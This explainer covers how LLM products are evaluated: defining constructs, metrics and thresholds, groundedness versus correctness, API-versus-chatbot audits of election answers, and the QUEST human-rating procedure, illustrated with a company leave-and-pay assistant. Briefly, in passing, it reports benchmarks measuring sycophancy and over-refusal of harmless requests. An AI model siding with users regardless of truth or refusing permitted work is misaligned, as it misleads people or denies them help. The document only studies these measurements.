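# Evaluation frameworks for LLM systems: what they prescribe and how far they are used in practice

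## What an evaluation framework is and what it has to settle

An evaluation framework is a method for judging how well a system does what people want from it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of product teams, concedes that "framework" is a somewhat elusive term and defines it as a structured approach that specifies which qualities to assess, which measurements to use and how to interpret the results. Teams that build products on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need a framework because the same model can end up in very different products. The study gives the examples of software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, which must not make a mistake that reverses the diagnosis, and a program that generates math stories for children, which has to hold their attention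 and also teach them something.

### An assistant for questions about leave and pay

Suppose a company gives its employees a chat assistant for questions about leave and pay. The assistant's language model was not trained on the company's rules, which are in a staff handbook, a pay calendar and a few dozen policy notes. The developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. When an employee types, "Can I carry unused leave into next year?", a search component finds the passages that best match the question. The software combines those passages, the question and standing instructions ("answer only from these passages; send pay disputes to a person in HR") into one text, the prompt, and the model writes a reply. This lowers the risk that the model will invent a rule, but it also adds new sources of error, since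 the search may return last year's handbook or the model may misread the right page.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes the established way programmers check software. A test case pairs an input with an expected output. The tester runs the program on the input and passes it if the actual output matches the expected one. This works well for a payroll calculator. If full-time staff get 25 days of leave, an employee on a 60% contract should see 15, and any other number is a bug.

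The assistant has no single right output of that kind. If the handbook lets employees carry over up to five days and use them by March 31, then "Yes, up to five days, if you take them by the end of March" and "Five at most, and they lapse after March 31" are both correct. A test that requires the exact wording of the first answer fails the second. A looser test that checks only for the word "five" passes the wrong answer "You can carry over five weeks." Software researchers call the difficulty of determining a definite correct output the test oracle problem.

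The replies also vary from one run to the next. A model usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance from a set of likely candidates, and developers can adjust the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, written at Google, add further causes: products often chain several model calls together, the data they fetch can be inconsistent, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the answer. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that providers also update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Replies vary measurably even on exam-style questions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions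 five times each to seven chatbot systems through their ordinary websites. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on average, and only 90.9% of the time for GPT 5.4 Thinking. One passed test is therefore weak evidence that the next employee with the same question will get a correct reply.

Metamorphic testing, the technique that Racharak and colleagues adapt to language models, gets round part of the problem. The tester checks a relation between two outputs and does not need to know the correct one. If $f$ is a known change to the input $x$, and $g$ is the change that $f$ ought to cause in the output, then a system $P$ should satisfy

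$$P(f(x)) = g(P(x)).$$

A search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing", and a tester can check this without knowing the true count. For the leave assistant, $f$ might replace "unused leave" with "leftover vacation", and the content of the answer should stay the same. But Racharak and colleagues worked with tasks that have short fixed answers (positive, negative or neutral; yes or no), where a program can easily check whether two outputs match. The leave assistant writes paragraphs, and deciding whether two paragraphs mean the same thing brings back the difficulty the technique was meant to avoid. Van der Maden and colleagues cite Biderman and others, who call this decision the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. An assistant that gives the same wrong allowance for both wordings would also pass the test.

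### Constructs, measurements, metrics and criteria

A team that has no list of correct outputs must decide what it wants from the answers and how to tell whether it is getting that. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish between decisions that practitioners often treat as one.

A *construct* is the quality to assess. It can be technical, such as whether the search finds the right passage, or concern people's experience or a wider outcome, such as usefulness or fairness across groups of employees. A *measurement* is a procedure that turns the construct into observations. A *metric* is a measurement that yields a number by a fixed rule. An HR officer who reads fifty replies and notes which would mislead a colleague is making a measurement, but the officer's judgment is not a metric. A *criterion* is the standard or threshold a result must meet to be good enough.

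Each step involves assumptions. A team that wants to know whether the assistant is helpful could count how many employees finish their task, ask employees how satisfied they are, or have someone rate the replies. An employee who receives a friendly, confident and wrong answer about parental leave may report high satisfaction. The satisfaction score would then measure helpfulness poorly, even if the team collected it carefully.

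The paper's own illustration uses accuracy. Accuracy is a construct, the F1 score is one way to measure it, and "F1 above 0.95" is a criterion. Some invented numbers show how far apart these decisions can lie. Suppose the assistant has to recognize pay disputes and pass them to a person. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 are disputes. The assistant passes on 40 questions, of which 30 really are disputes. Its precision, the share of the questions it passed on that were disputes, is 30/40 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the disputes that it passed on, is 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

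$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

The assistant misses the criterion by a wide margin. A colleague could instead measure the same construct by the share of all questions that the assistant sorted correctly. It made 30 mistakes in 1,000 (10 needless referrals and 20 missed disputes), so this share is 0.97, which clears a threshold of 0.95. Only the metric differs, while the construct, the data and the threshold are the same. The share is high because most questions are not disputes, and an assistant that never passed anything on would score exactly 0.95.

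The threshold is a separate choice. If the team lowered it to 0.65, the assistant would pass on F1 without having improved. The right value depends on how much harm a missed dispute does and how much time HR has for needless referrals, so no formula can supply it. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore treat a threshold as a judgment about values. Neither figure measures whether the assistant answered the other questions correctly, which is a different construct.

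Terms vary across the field. Wang and colleagues, for example, use "accuracy" as a metric, meaning the fraction of items that a system answers correctly. The distinction still helps a team work out why its evaluation is useless, since a better metric won't fix the evaluation if the team has not yet agreed on what "helpful" means.

### Methods, software and official guidance

Practitioners use the word "framework" for three kinds of thing, and they do not all settle the same decisions.

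Written methods are procedures that people follow. One example is QUEST, a scheme in which people rate answers about health care. Others come from measurement theory, the study of how to quantify qualities that no instrument can measure directly. The guide by Rudd and colleagues describes how a team can start from its goals, choose test data and metrics, and then run the tests.

Software libraries such as Ragas and DeepEval compute scores. According to Racharak and colleagues, Ragas scores RAG systems on how well the retrieved text supports the answer, how well the answer addresses the question and how focused the retrieved text is. They describe DeepEval as offering more than 14 metrics in a form that resembles Pytest, a common tool for testing ordinary software.

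In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published official guidance called the AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out what an organization should do to manage the risks of its AI systems, but largely leaves the choice of tests to the organization.

A developer using Ragas for the leave assistant gets ready-made measurements for three constructs, but somebody still has to decide whether those are the qualities employees need and what score is good enough to launch.

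### Testing the model and testing the product

A framework also has to settle what the team is testing. Model-level evaluation tests a language model alone, usually on public benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Product-level evaluation tests the complete system in the setting where people use it, including the interface and the steps around it. Many evaluations fall between the two, because researchers send questions through an application programming interface (API), the access route companies provide for developers, and then draw conclusions about the chatbot. They use the API because it lets them automate thousands of questions. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health advice, notes that most evaluations in that field work this way, although the chatbot's built-in instructions and memory of earlier chats may change its answers.

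This point was at issue in a dispute about voting information. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The figure was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR covered the test in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

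The two statements can both be true, because the safeguards may have been off for part of the test and switching them on may have changed the share of wrong answers very little. Companies also add features to their own products that a developer's request may never reach. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company brought voting information from the organization Democracy Works into ChatGPT. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* reports that Anthropic announced a banner on Claude.ai that would send people with questions about registration or polling places to a nonpartisan voting resource. Whether such a banner should affect a score depends on the construct. It does not correct a wrong date in the answer beside it, but a voter who follows the link may still arrive on the right day. Gardner reports figures for two such constructs,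 finding that 13.9% of the answers contained something wrong or outdated and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

A similar argument arose in 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models on election questions and rated half of the answers inaccurate. PBS reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what users experience. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta said that its Llama 2 model was meant for developers and that the public used a different product, Meta AI. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots. They defended the method by saying that the chatbots run on the same underlying infrastructure.

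Wang and colleagues have since measured how much the access route matters. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat websites, submitting each pair within seconds. All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with the user regardless of who is in the right, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API. On one reasoning benchmark the ranking also depended on the route, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but came out slightly behind it on the website. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' built-in instructions to the API requests barely changed the typical gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4 regardless of direction.

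These results weaken the testers' defense, because shared infrastructure evidently does not guarantee the same answers. They also give little support to the companies' objection, which implies that the public product performs better than the API. On average, Wang and colleagues found the opposite. But their experiment does not settle the voting case, because they switched off web search and other tools where they could, and those are the features most likely to help a product give the right polling date. They also could not confirm that the website and the API were running the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves.

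Unlike the voters, the company with the leave assistant builds on the API. Its assistant therefore lacks any safeguards that the provider adds only to its own chat website, and an API test may describe the underlying model quite well. But that test can't show whether the search finds the current handbook or whether the instructions send a pay dispute to HR. To check that, the team has to put employees' questions to the assistant itself, with its documents and instructions in place.

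## Choosing and defining the qualities to assess

A company can test its whole leave assistant with the right documents and real questions and still learn little, because the people involved may want different things from it. Suppose the HR manager asks for "reliable" replies, meaning replies that match current policy. The developer takes the word to mean replies that add nothing to the handbook, and an employee might take it to mean getting the same answer on Monday and on Friday. A single reliability score would give at most one of them the information they want.

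Political scientists have the same difficulty with words such as "democracy". In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier described a series of steps for getting from such a word to data. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts these steps to generative AI. It argues that the qualities people want to measure in these systems are abstract and often disputed, like those social scientists study, and that evaluators should borrow social scientists' methods.

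### From a vague idea to a measurement

The scheme has four levels. The *background concept* is everything that people understand by a word such as "groundedness". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, chosen from those meanings, that specifies what an evaluator should look for. *Measurement instruments* are the means of looking for it, such as instructions for raters, a classifier or a scoring rule. The *measurements* are the values the instruments produce.

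Wallach and colleagues call the three steps from one level to the next, in order, systematization, operationalization and application. In a further process, interrogation, evaluators check whether the instruments and results are valid, and may then return to any earlier level.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. To measure how much of it a system produces, a team first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then picks a definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. The team can't count occurrences from that definition alone, so it searches social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark such text, for instance likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The team adds up the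 indicators to get the amount of demeaning text.

The team decides who will do the counting only at this stage. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups know from experience what is demeaning, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. In practice the steps overlap, since a team that lacks the resources to count twenty patterns may go back and define the concept with eight.

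Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps people tell which of the two they disagree about. A colleague who notices that the patterns include no common slurs is objecting to the definition, while one who finds a bug that leaves a pattern out of the sum is objecting to the instrument. Objecting to the definition requires no technical knowledge, and Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and members of the affected groups to be able to do it. If the definition exists only inside a program or a set of rating instructions, hardly anyone outside machine learning can object to it.

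### Groundedness in the leave assistant

The background concept of groundedness is broad, so the team has to choose which meaning to assess. A developer may take it to mean that a reply invents nothing, a lawyer that it points to the right clause, and the HR manager that it follows company policy.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, worked out a definition that a team could adopt almost unchanged. They call the quality "attributable to identified sources" and test it in two steps. The evaluator first restates a sentence so that it makes sense on its own. Suppose an employee who has asked about carrying over leave adds, "And on a 60% contract?", and the assistant replies, "Then it's three." The full meaning is "An employee on a 60% contract can carry three days of unused leave into next year." The evaluator then places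 the words "According to these passages" in front of it. If $s$ is the restated sentence, $t$ the time at which someone reads it and $P$ the set of passages, then $s$ is attributable to $P$ when an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm

$$\text{"According to } P,\ s\text{"}, \quad \text{with } s \text{ interpreted at time } t.$$

The time matters because a phrase like "next year" changes its meaning every January.

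The passages can support the sentence without repeating it word for word. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, which supports the claim that he was 25 at the time. In another, three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows which three films make up the trilogy. Support for the leave assistant's "three days" also depends on what the reader knows if the handbook says "five days, pro rata for part-time staff". The team should decide in advance whether to assume that readers know what "pro rata" means, so that raters don't decide this differently.

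With this definition, the indicators could be the number of factual claims in a reply and how many of them the passages support. The instrument could be a page of instructions for two HR officers or a prompt for an LLM judge (a language model that scores the replies). A measurement could be "four claims, three supported".

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether such measurements are valid, and most of them can be checked here with little effort. The definition and instructions should look reasonable to a colleague (face validity) and cover what matters in the concept and nothing else (content validity). If the officers and a separately validated tool apply the same definition, their results should be similar (convergent validity). The results should not merely track some other quality, such as politeness (discriminant validity). They should fit what the team already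 knows, for example that the assistant invents more when the search finds nothing (hypothesis validity), and help predict related events, such as employees' complaints about invented rules (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. For example, a team that rewards groundedness alone may end up with an assistant that copies out paragraphs of the handbook.

Defining the quality is only part of specifying a measurement task. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose a template for the whole task: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". They argue that evaluators should define all four parts with equal care. For the leave assistant, the task might be to measure the prevalence of ungroundedness in replies, each read with its question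 and passages, from all the replies employees receive in an ordinary month.

Changing any part of the definition changes the result. For example, the score depends on the amount of text judged at a time. If 100 replies contain four claims each, and 20 of the replies contain one unsupported claim, then the passages support 95% of the claims, but only 80% of the replies are free of unsupported claims. The choice of instances also matters, because a rater who sees the reply "Then it's three" without the conversation cannot judge it.

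It is easy to choose the wrong population. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an imaginary search engine, ChatSearch, whose makers know from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) that it can produce stereotypes. They want to know how often it does so in typical use. If they sampled from the red teamers' attempts, they would vastly overestimate the problem. The leave assistant's developers could easily make the opposite mistake by writing test questions that they know the handbook answers, when employees also ask about cases it never mentions.

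The template has the acknowledged limitation that it doesn't help anyone decide which task to set or what to do with the result. A company could fill in all four parts perfectly for groundedness without noticing that it should be measuring a different quality.

### Grounded, correct and useful replies

For example, suppose last year's handbook let employees carry over ten days of leave until March 31, while the current one allows only five. The table gives four possible replies to an employee who asks about carrying over leave.

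| Reply | Passage that the search found | Grounded? | Correct? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, up to five days, by March 31." | Current handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, up to ten days, by March 31." | Last year's handbook | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, up to five days, by March 31." | Last year's handbook | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The handbook has rules on carrying over leave." | Current handbook | Yes | Yes | No |

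The second reply passes the "according to" test because ten days is the figure in the old handbook. An employee who trusts the reply will lose five days of leave. A groundedness score cannot reveal this mistake, since the model didn't make anything up. The third reply is a lucky guess, so it scores low even though it gives the employee the right answer. The fourth reply contains nothing false or unsupported, but it doesn't help the employee.

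The team therefore needs three definitions. A reply is grounded if the passages support its claims. It is correct if its claims agree with the policy in force on the day of the question. To check this, a rater needs a source other than the retrieved passages. A reply is useful if the employee can act on it. Rashkin and colleagues also separate groundedness from correctness. They avoid judging whether a statement is true and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

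In its guidance for developers of RAG systems, Microsoft also defines groundedness and correctness separately and recommends reading the scores together. High groundedness with low correctness may mean that the source documents are faulty. Microsoft adds that some products should put groundedness first, because their documents contain false information by design and the replies must preserve it. But an example in the guide shows that people still apply the term "grounded" differently. The documents mention Einstein and quantum mechanics separately, and the system replies that Einstein developed quantum mechanics. Microsoft calls this reply grounded but factually incorrect. By Rashkin and colleagues' test, it isn't grounded either, because nobody could truthfully say "According to these documents, Einstein developed quantum mechanics."

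The same thing could happen in the leave assistant. If one passage says that unused leave lapses on March 31 and another says that managers can approve unpaid leave, the assistant might reply that managers can extend the March 31 deadline. Neither passage supports that claim, even though both managers and the deadline are mentioned in them. A rater who looks for details that appear in the passages will pass the reply, and a rater who applies the "according to" test will fail it, though both believe they are judging groundedness.

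Teams that use ready-made evaluation software still have to choose how to define a quality. Microsoft's page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes two tools for scoring groundedness. One uses an LLM judge with a "well-rounded" definition and a scale from 1 to 5, on which 3 is a pass by default. The other uses a "strict" definition and returns only true or false. A reply with one harmless addition could pass the first and fail the second. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, the source code for an LLM judge of groundedness, contains a prompt that begins by defining groundedness as how faithfully a response adheres to the information in the context. That opening defines one abstract word with another and does not specify whether arithmetic or general knowledge counts as adhering.

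Other labels overlap. According to the tools page, the "relevance" score covers accuracy and completeness as well as direct relevance. Microsoft's guide defines relevance more narrowly, as how closely the response relates to the question. A reply that answers the question with an outdated figure is relevant under the narrow definition but arguably not under the broad one. A developer who sees a low score under the broad definition can't tell whether the reply was off topic, incomplete or wrong.

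### How often evaluators skip the definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that this sort of confusion is normal in machine learning, because researchers and practitioners often appear to go from the background concept to the instrument without settling on a definition in between. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, describes them as jumping "straight" from one to the other, with little or no explicit systematization.

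Their clearest evidence comes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype in general terms, but neither specifies which observable features of a text make it one, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to use their own understanding. One worker might count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype and another might not, so the resulting scores mix the two views.

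The problem also affects qualities that sound technical. To measure how much a model repeats its training data word for word, evaluators must decide how long a passage has to be to count. Wallach and colleagues ask whether the threshold should be 30 or 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and whether a translation counts. Courts and regulators may care about the answer, since the measurements feed into disputes over copyright and privacy.

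These are selected examples in a paper that argues for a position, so they can't show how common the problem is. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide some numbers in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these down using keyword searches and a language model, and 29 experts then selected and analyzed 445 articles that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

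Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the quality had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both explicit and widely accepted. Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

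The review's figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. One main reviewer coded each article. When a second reviewer coded a sample of 46, the two agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It covers tests of models, so it gives no direct estimate for product teams.

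Even so, most of these researchers did write a definition. But Wallach and colleagues object to definitions that stop before they reach anything observable, and StereoSet would still count as a benchmark with a definition. The review did not count how many definitions are specific enough for two people to apply them in the same way.

A definition can also be good enough for one claim and too weak for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, generally valid for measuring how well a model answers such questions, but ask for more clarity where people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning. Wallach and colleagues place it among the benchmarks for mathematical reasoning that lack an explicit definition of that skill. These judgments are compatible because they concern different constructs. Similarly, a test of whether the leave assistant repeats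 the handbook accurately may be good for that purpose without showing that the assistant gives employees correct advice.

Some evaluators reply that existing tests more or less work and that they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues answer that evaluators who already do this should find it easy to write their assumptions down, so that others can check them. They admit that changing current habits will take a lot of work. In their 2024 paper, they also concede that better measurements will not necessarily improve the systems.

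### Ready-made lists of qualities

A team can take its constructs from a published list. Percy Liang and colleagues introduced an early and influential collection, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), in 2022. It grouped benchmarks under headings such as reasoning, and its published results eventually covered 142 models on 51 benchmarks. Like MMLU, it is a model-level evaluation.

QUEST is closer to a product team's needs. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. The studies were published between January 2018 and February 2024 and found through PubMed, an index of medical research. The paper sorts the qualities they assessed into 17 dimensions and groups these under five principles, whose initials spell QUEST.

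| Principle | Dimensions | A matching question about the leave assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy; relevance; currency; comprehensiveness; consistency; agreement; usefulness | Does the reply give this year's rule? (currency) |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding; reasoning | Did it realize that the employee works part-time? (understanding) |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity; empathy | Does it respond with tact to someone asking about bereavement leave? (empathy) |
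| Safety and harm | Bias; harm; self-awareness; fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | Does it admit that the handbook doesn't cover the case? (self-awareness) |
| Trust and confidence | Trust; satisfaction | Was the employee happy with the exchange? (satisfaction) |

The list helps a team notice qualities it has overlooked, most obviously currency. Developers who had thought only about invented rules would see the word, remember last year's handbook and add a check. Tam and colleagues don't expect every team to use all 17 dimensions. In one of their worked cases, a hospital that wants a model to summarize emergency-room notes prioritizes accuracy and comprehensiveness over currency.

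QUEST's list comes from a review of published studies, so it is limited to what researchers have chosen to assess, and they may have missed something that patients or staff care about. QUEST has no dimension for whether the documents supplied to the system support its answer, although this is a basic question for any RAG product. The closest dimensions, accuracy and fabrication, concern facts in general.

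In the emergency-room case, a summary is accurate if it reflects the key points of the original notes, whereas in QUEST's table of definitions, a response is accurate if it is factually correct. If a doctor wrote down the wrong dose and the model copied it, the summary would be accurate by the first definition but not the second. QUEST's list has only one word for groundedness and correctness, but the hospital needs to treat them as separate constructs.

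Several dimensions overlap as well. Accuracy requires a response to be factually correct. Agreement requires it to fit established facts and, separately, not to contradict itself. Consistency requires the same quality and accuracy for every query. If two employees ask the leave assistant the same question and one gets the wrong number of days, a rater could take off points under all three. Tam and colleagues also list omissions among the concepts related to accuracy, so a reply that leaves out the March 31 deadline could lose points under both accuracy and comprehensiveness. Averaging the dimensions will then count some mistakes more than once.

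Applying the template of Chouldechova and colleagues to the list reveals another difficulty: the dimensions do not all describe the same kind of instance. A rater can judge clarity from one reply but needs several replies to similar questions to judge consistency. Satisfaction is felt by the user, so an outside rater can only guess at it.

Part of the trouble is that Tam and colleagues adapted most of the QUEST definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which is written to explain unfamiliar words, not to help two nurses reach the same verdict on the same summary. In the four-level scheme, most QUEST dimensions lie somewhere between a background concept and a systematized one. Teams using the framework have to make the definitions more specific by writing guidelines and training their raters. Tam and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point that might miss the nuances of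 a particular use.

Choosing a quality from a list by its familiar label is risky, even when a test for it already exists. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the quality each was supposed to measure, using HELM's headings where available. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should do well on the other.

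Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", frequently produced almost unrelated rankings of models, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Among ability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks matched each other, so the two labels did not distinguish separate qualities. In a statistical comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the format of the questions and scoring predicted the similarity of rankings better than a shared label did.

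The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that reports both an accuracy score and a bias score. One item describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ's accuracy score were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, the accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a new model.

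As the paper acknowledges, two sound bias benchmarks may agree only weakly because bias may consist of several independent things, and each benchmark may measure different ones. General differences in ability between models could also account for some of the similarity between reasoning and knowledge. The data do, however, show a clear distinction between refusal and over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal. Researchers had noticed and defined over-refusal, which refusal benchmarks couldn't detect, before they built benchmarks for it.

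### Qualities drawn from the product

The other route starts from what people notice about the product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 14 of whom described finding their constructs this way. They gathered remarks from users, developers, experts and managers, looked for themes and replaced broad words with narrower ones. "Appropriate" became "appropriate tone and persona for context". For a team that generates stories, "engaging" became the quality of the storyline and how well the interaction worked. One practitioner kept a growing list of things he had liked or disliked in the outputs, asked himself what had caused each reaction, and used the answers as criteria.

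Constructs of this kind have an advantage over any general list because they come from the product's actual failures. But they seem to require output that people can react to. One participant said she couldn't know what good looked like before the product was released. The leave assistant's team might not think of "passes pay disputes to a person" as a quality until it had seen the assistant try to settle one.

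The narrower wordings still need defining. "Appropriate tone and persona for context" limits the assessment to how the system speaks, excluding, say, the length of its replies. But because it contains the word "appropriate", two people can still disagree about whether a joke in a reply about sick leave passes. Another team replaced "useful" with "saves money or improves quality". This combines two constructs that may conflict, since an assistant can save money by giving worse answers.

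These constructs may also fail outside the product they were designed for. One interviewee described the difficulty of using a list of blocked words to judge whether content is appropriate in a music catalog, where the lyrics contain every word on the list and one artist is called Child Abuse. The definition of "appropriate content" has to change from one product to the next, even if the label stays the same.

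Disagreement within the team is harder to see. Ten of the interviewees had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what an evaluation was for. One, who worked on legal software, said the employer worried mostly about invented statements, the technical staff wanted to know whether their settings were right, and the vendor and the users probably each cared about something else. Another called a meeting to clarify what everyone meant and found that they had been talking about completely different things. The designers and product managers were thinking about people's experience of the product, but the engineers were not.

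That meeting ended with an agreement to measure groundedness. The product managers could understand it because it meant whether the customer's documents supported the answer. The participant said it was also the construct her colleagues "were rejecting the least".

Choosing a quality that nobody objects to has advantages. Everyone can explain it, and a team that measures one modest thing may learn more than a team that is still arguing. But the lack of objections doesn't show that groundedness was what anyone wanted most. Unless the team also measured people's experience, the designers had given up their concern to reach agreement, and someone reading the scores later couldn't tell. The team also agreed on groundedness without defining it, so an engineer who applied the "according to" test and a product manager who wanted answers to be true could both have voted for it.

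Other teams dropped qualities that were difficult to assess, and one participant reported that colleagues had given up on relevance because it was "too hard to measure". Whether a reply is useful to an employee on parental leave is also hard to measure, so the leave assistant's evaluation could omit it too.

Users' reactions can show that a definition is wrong even when the whole team agrees on it. A researcher who worked on a voice interface for cars described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff considered the response incorrect and called it a bug, but the user was delighted, found it useful and felt that the system had done just what they wanted.

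Van der Maden and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts and did not compare products built with derived constructs against products built with a list. A team can use both. The leave assistant's developers could take the failures they have seen, define each one closely enough for two HR officers to recognize it, and then read through QUEST's 17 dimensions for anything they missed. The list includes currency but not the transfer of pay disputes, which an HR officer could tell them about.

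## Measuring with human raters

Once the leave assistant's team has defined groundedness, correctness and usefulness, it has to apply them to actual replies. Human raters are the obvious choice because an HR officer can see at once that two differently worded paragraphs state the same rule. But raters cost money and often disagree, and a well-written reply can mislead them. A team therefore has to decide how many replies to rate, who should rate them and what to do when raters disagree.

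QUEST, the health-care framework with the 17 dimensions, comes with a full procedure for this.

### The QUEST procedure

Tam and colleagues divide human evaluation into three phases. In the planning phase, a team writes down the model's goals and tasks, the people who will use it or be affected by it, and the criteria for success, including a comparison with the organization's current practice. It then chooses the dimensions to rate, sets the number of outputs and recruits the raters. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six raters for clinical decision support (software that helps staff decide on a diagnosis or treatment), and 100 outputs and four raters for uses such as medical education.

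In the implementation and adjudication phase, the raters receive training and a checklist that defines every option on every scale. They then rate the outputs, and the team calculates how well the ratings agree. If agreement is poor, a panel of experts discusses the differences and updates the guidelines, and the raters train and rate again. This continues until they reach consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) of 0.7 or more. In the scoring and review phase, the team takes the mean or median rating for each dimension and compares the results with automatic scores.

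Two invented hospital cases show the steps in use. In one, about summarizing emergency-room notes, a committee samples 130 notes and recruits four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist as raters. The recruits get two hours of training, rate ten summaries as a trial and discuss their disagreements. The committee then revises the guidelines, and the raters spend two weeks on the final evaluation.

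In the other case, a model sorts arriving patients into emergency, non-emergency and self-care at home. Triage experts first decide 130 cases without seeing the model's answers. Three other physicians and three nurses then compare the model's decisions with the experts' and with their own. They judge ten dimensions, from accuracy to empathy, and rate the model's advice on next steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Having the experts decide first is a good precaution, since a physician who has already read "non-emergency" may be more likely to miss a heart attack.

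### How many replies and how many raters

Tam and colleagues took their recommended sample sizes from the 75th percentile of the studies they reviewed. This is much more than researchers usually collect. In the median study of clinical decision support, two people rated 22 outputs. But a percentile of past studies mostly reflects how much time and money earlier researchers had, and it doesn't show how precisely 130 outputs will measure anything.

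Suppose the leave assistant gives a seriously harmful reply once in every 100. The chance that 130 randomly chosen replies include none of these is

$$0.99^{130} \approx 0.27.$$

The team would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no harmful replies. It would need about 300 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That may be excessive for questions about leave, but 130 seems low for emergency triage, where rare mistakes matter most.

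The number of raters is also uncertain. QUEST recommends six for clinical uses, and the triage case uses six, but the committee in the note-summary case recruits seven and treats that as QUEST's minimum. One extra rater makes little practical difference, but the inconsistency suggests that neither figure comes from a calculation.

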